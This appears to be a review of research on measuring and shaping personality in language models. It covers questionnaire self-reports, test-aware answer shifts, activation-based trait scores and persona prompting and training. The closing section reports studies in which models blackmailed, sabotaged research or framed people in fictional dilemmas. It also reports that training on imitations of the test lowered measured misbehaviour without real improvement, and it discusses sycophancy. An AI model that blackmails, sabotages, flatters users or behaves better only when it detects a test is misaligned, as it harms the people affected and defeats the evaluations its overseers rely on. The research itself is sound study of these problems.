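The models still had the persona description in the prompt when they rated themselves, so they could answer correctly by consulting it. A steady self-report therefore shows little more than that the model can still read its instructions. The fall in the observers' ratings is more informative, but it may not be entirely due to fading personas. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics where ADHD shows less, and that language models may rate longer texts differently.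 The observers also agreed less with one another by turn 18. Five psychologists had checked the method on 20 short narratives, and their ratings closely matched the models', but they did not check it on long conversations.

Models with no assigned persona rated themselves at about 15 out of 36, while observers rated them below 2. So questionnaire answers can differ widely from what observers see from the start, and can also stay the same while the visible persona weakens. This is another reason not to infer from questionnaires alone whether behaviour is stable.

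### When the prompt reveals a personality test

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that are now several generations old. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of between one and 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. The items stayed the same, but a larger batch made it more obvious that they came from a personality test.

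| Trait, GPT-4 | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the flattering direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. The shift persisted when the researchers paraphrased the items, randomized their order or changed the temperature. When they reworded every item so that agreement counted against the trait, the shift fell by about half. Response bias may therefore explain some of the shift, but probably not all of it.

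Salecha and colleagues think the models were responding to signs of a test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. But how often a model recognized the survey does not fully predict how much its scores shifted. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, GPT-3.5's scores moved by 0.48 human standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus. Better evidence comes from a more direct experiment, in which the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and gave it only one item. Its scores moved about as much as they did with five items at a time.

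Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked* describes the effect as a desire to appear likable. The experiments show that the answers depend on cues that a test is under way, which does not require a desire. It is also unclear which of GPT-4's scores are distorted. With one item per prompt, most of its scores were close to 3, which could reflect candour or noncommittal answers to questions without context. An assistant trained to be kind might also be accurate when it describes itself as kind.

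Whatever the cause, scores from batches of items are hard to compare with scores from single items. Salecha and colleagues recommend using several kinds of measurement, including measures of behaviour. A newer approach makes the model choose between two statements that sound equally good, so that it can't simply pick the more flattering one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses such pairs and recommends reporting both a model's profile and how easily that profile shifts towards desirable answers.

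### Reading traits from internal activations

If a model's answers depend so much on the prompt, it might be better to measure personality from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) takes this approach.

They first have the model answer a set of questions with instructions to express a trait, then with instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gives a direction for the trait. The model also answers under a neutral prompt, and the researchers calculate how far its activations lie along the line from "avoid" (0) to "express" (1). Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the two extreme sets of answers from 0 to 100. The final score is then

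score = low rating + position × (high rating − low rating)

If the extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral activations lie 0.4 of the way from the low extreme to the high one, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Ma and colleagues compared the activation method with two inventories and with open-ended answers that GPT-4.1-mini scored. They used ten sets of varied questions for each method. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the standard deviations were 0.38 to 2.49 points with the activation method and 2.17 to 18.10 with the inventories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for Llama-3-8B, with every method on a scale from 0 to 100.

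| Trait | 50-item inventory | 120-item inventory | Open answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Agreeableness | 77.5 ± 5.1 | 85.4 ± 2.2 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| Neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

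The activation scores are the steadiest on every trait, but that does not make them correct. Different methods give the same model different scores, and Llama's extraversion ranges from 39 to 74 depending on the method.

The method still depends on prompts, which define what it means to express or avoid each trait, and on a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, whose ratings set the ends of the scale. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that a neutral response may not lie on a straight line between the extremes. Because the method needs access to a model's internals, outsiders cannot use it on most leading commercial models. Ma and colleagues tried it on only three models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test whether a model with a higher score behaves differently in other tasks.

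## Do the scores predict behaviour, and what does shaping a persona change?

Personality scores are useful in people because they help predict behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for language models in *The Personality Illusion*, and found almost no reliable connection between models' answers about themselves and their choices in tasks. Two replies in June 2026 changed the questionnaire to check whether the test had been fair.

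### Self-reports and choices

Han and colleagues first gave the BFI and a self-control questionnaire to the base and instruction-tuned versions of six small open models. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no clear difference in extraversion or conscientiousness. Their answers also varied about 40% less between runs.

The paper treats coefficients of 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism as differences in standard deviations between tuned and untuned models, but they come from a logistic regression that uses a model's trait scores to predict whether it is tuned. The openness coefficient means that a model scoring one standard deviation higher on openness has about 4.4 times (e^1.48) the odds of being tuned, if its other scores stay the same.

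The researchers then gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four tasks adapted from psychology. The first measures risk-taking with a card game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn rewards and bad ones bring penalties. In the second, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and scores higher for sycophancy if it switches sides. The third measures social bias through the words a model associates with different groups. The fourth measures honesty by testing whether the model's confidence in its factual answers matches its accuracy and stays the same when it reviews them.

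Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people. About 5% would have been significant by chance if traits and tasks were unrelated, so the self-reports may have some relation to behaviour. But a high score was about as likely to go with less of the expected behaviour as with more, which makes it hard to infer conduct from a questionnaire. Links ran in the human direction somewhat more often in the largest models, at 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50%.

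A weakness of this design is that the analysis for each model compares only runs of that model, which differ only in temperature, random seed and a default system prompt. It tests whether a model is more sycophantic on runs where it reports more agreeableness. A stable disposition would be the same on every run, so the analysis could not find a correlation between it and behaviour.

Han and colleagues partly addressed this by deliberately creating larger differences. They told models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, then told them to be self-controlled and measured risk-taking. They used another logistic regression to test how well the results predicted whether a run had used the persona. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 3.95, but sycophancy was not (0.03, p = 0.67). Each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the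 odds that a run had used the agreeable persona by about 52, compared with 1.03 for sycophancy.

The null result for sycophancy did not hold for every version of the persona prompt. Across the three versions, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one estimate was significant. The self-control persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking in any version.

### Two attempts to give self-reports a fairer test

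In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, argue that the Big Five were a poor choice for predicting behaviour. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. The earlier study also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model's stated intentions were not in the prompt when it made its choices.

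The new study compared the Big Five, across 11 models, with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions towards a specific act help predict whether they do it. These questions are about specific intentions, such as whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

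When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. For the best Big Five traits, the figure was 0.06 to 0.07. Of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Even the weak link found in humans would predict more. Each correlation used about 54 runs, so if the true correlation were 0.20 throughout, roughly 27 of the 88 should have been significant.

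Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations weakened the link between answers and behaviour for some tasks but not others. The first two columns of numbers in the table show correlations between answers to the specific questions and behaviour. The last column compares a model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
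|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case. Models described themselves fairly similarly in both settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one setting did not predict their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. The questionnaire in effect acted as an instruction, so much of the agreement between what models said and what they did came from the test itself.

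On the implicit bias task, models consistently produced more stereotyped associations when they stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern, and they left the task out of the 0.40 average. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Qwen 235B, the only model that had done better than chance in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent in most cases, but it did not restore the link for any of the nine models that had lost it.

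Another possible reason the Big Five predict models' behaviour poorly is that they describe people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. All five scales were highly reliable, with alphas of at least .93.

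This study compares models with one another, so it could detect a stable disposition. The models wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings are not the main reason for the low correlation, because the human ratings correlated 0.51 on average with those of three language models acting as judges. People agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with their ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's guardedness score was slightly below average in its self-report but nearly two standard deviations above average in the human ratings.

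Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with only 25 models its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was also a weak predictor of how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it is real, a developer who checks a model's self-description against another model's ratings could conclude that the description is accurate when human users would disagree. Many persona-shaping experiments rely on such automatic judges.

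### Shaping what a model writes

The simplest way to shape a persona is to ask for it in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, developed a three-step method called personality prompting. They start with a plain instruction naming the trait, expand it into a list of adjectives from psychological research, and have the model turn the adjectives into a short description of a person with that trait. They then put this description at the start of every prompt.

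This raised GPT-3.5's agreeableness score on the inventory from 3.58 to 5.00 and its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 3.75. The plain instruction did equally well on extraversion and slightly better on conscientiousness, but it lowered neuroticism to 2.83 instead of raising it. The portrait of an extravert also changed other traits, raising conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and roughly halving neuroticism.

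The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write short essays about what it would feel and do in imagined situations. Fifty people compared essays written under personality prompting with neutral ones. Between 68% and 90% recognised an increase in the intended trait, but only 45% recognised a decrease in conscientiousness, which is no better than guessing. The questionnaire used one essay for each direction of each trait, so a single unusual essay could change a result considerably. The essays are also still self-reports, because in them the model describes what it would do.

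For finer control, Serapio-García and colleagues collected 104 adjectives that mark the high and low ends of the five traits, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and combined them with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to make nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models, the correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score, averaged over the traits, was 0.80 or more. Moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but in the best models each trait's score shifted by about 2.5 points or more on average.

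The same prompts also changed how models wrote social media posts. A program that estimates personality from text rated the posts of four models, and its ratings correlated with the requested levels at 0.68 to 0.82 on average. In its posts, Flan-PaLM often used words like "happy" and "relaxing" when prompted for the lowest level of neuroticism, and words like "hate" and "stressed" when prompted for the highest.

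Questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of the posts at 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the test captures a personality that shows in behaviour. But the same prompts set the trait for both the test and the posts, much as the biographies did in the validation experiment. The prompts also covered each trait evenly from one extreme to the other, and correlations tend to be higher in a sample with so many extreme cases than in an ordinary group of people.

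Other researchers train the model instead of prompting it. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores. They trained a generator for each trait on these posts and used the generators to write 100,000 lines of dialogue, each showing a high or low level of one trait. They then trained two versions of Llama 3 on this dialogue.

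The training worked, but on the larger model it added little to prompting. With a prompt alone, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged a BFI score of 5.0 when asked for high traits and 1.6 when asked for low ones. The best training method reached 5.0 and 1.3, and the trained model still needed a prompt naming the trait and level.

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026) lets the user set each trait anywhere from 0 to 100. A small network turns the five numbers into 64 vectors, which go in front of the text the model reads and work like a prompt that isn't made of words. The network learns from both dialogue and questionnaires whose answers are calculated from the requested profile. If the target for extraversion is 75, for example, the correct answer on a five-point scale is 4 for a forward-keyed item and 2 for a reverse-keyed one. A second stage of training makes the conversation sound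 more natural.

On two questionnaires kept out of training, the requested and measured trait levels correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. The typical error was 9 to 12 points, compared with 18 to 25 for a prompt that stated the numbers. Cho and colleagues also had pairs of models with different profiles talk to each other, and asked people which model showed more of a given trait. People were right 79% of the time, compared with 73% when the models had ordinary prompts. Some pairs must have had similar targets, so a perfect score was not to be expected.

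The questionnaire training also affected conversation. Without it, the judge models' accuracy fell from 75% to 51%, about chance. So a model's answers about itself can be closely connected to how it converses, at least when training links both to the same five numbers.

### Style and choices

These successes are compatible with the failure that Han and colleagues reported, because the experiments measured different things. The posts, essays and conversations show that a persona changes how a model's writing sounds, while the sycophancy and card tasks measured which option the model picked. Adjectives describing an anxious person directly guide a model's choice of words, but a model told to be "kind" and "cooperative" could reasonably either keep or change its answer to a moral dilemma.

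The distinction is not absolute, because the personas Li and colleagues gave their models also affected scores on reasoning benchmarks, where style should count for little. When a prompt told the larger Llama model to be highly neurotic, its average score in mathematics was 29%, compared with 62% under a prompt for low neuroticism and 60% with no persona. One of the two training methods produced a similar gap, and the other a much smaller one. The paper connects this with research showing that anxiety can interfere with people's thinking. But a model playing an anxious character might also give worse answers because the character seems like someone who would get the questions wrong, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

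A persona can change what a model does as well as how it sounds. Han and colleagues tested only two personas, each on one task, which is not enough to show that personas never affect choices. But their results do show that a large change in questionnaire scores can come with almost no change in a plausibly related behaviour, so a persona's effect on each behaviour has to be tested directly.

### What this means for persona alignment

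Developers who work on persona alignment want a model's default character to hold up in situations they did not anticipate. High agreeableness and low neuroticism scores are weak evidence that it will, because a prompt of a few sentences can produce the same profile and ordinary instruction tuning tends to push models towards it.

Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that developers could use their tests to predict toxic behaviour before release, and could make models safer by steering them away from very low agreeableness and high neuroticism. The experiment with social media posts supports such steering as a way to reduce hostile or miserable language. It gives little reason to expect that a high agreeableness score will predict whether a model would deceive its user during a task.

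Developers can more directly target the behaviour of concern instead of a broad trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which Han and colleagues describe as directions in a model's internal activity for tendencies such as sycophancy and hallucination. Developers can switch these on or off while the model is running. But changing the internal activity does not guarantee a matching change in the output. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) altered neurons that respond to particular Big Five traits. This shifted a reading of the model's internal state more reliably than it shifted the trait label the model produced. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, steering vectors for the Big Five made the intended trait easy to recognise, but people rated the resulting conversations 20 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74 for ordinary prompts.

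The best evidence that character training can change conduct comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

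Training worked even better with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation of its own. This training brought misbehaviour close to zero with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the most effective set of imitation dilemmas, and it did better on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

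Persona seems to affect behaviour. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the character it had learned in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they are meant to behave.

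None of this relied on a personality score. Kutasov and colleagues judged the training by what the models did, including in situations unlike the training examples. Testing in those situations was essential because training on imitations of the test dilemmas lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the results of the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem solved. Training a model to give agreeable answers on a questionnaire carries the same risk, and a questionnaire is even further from the behaviour that matters.
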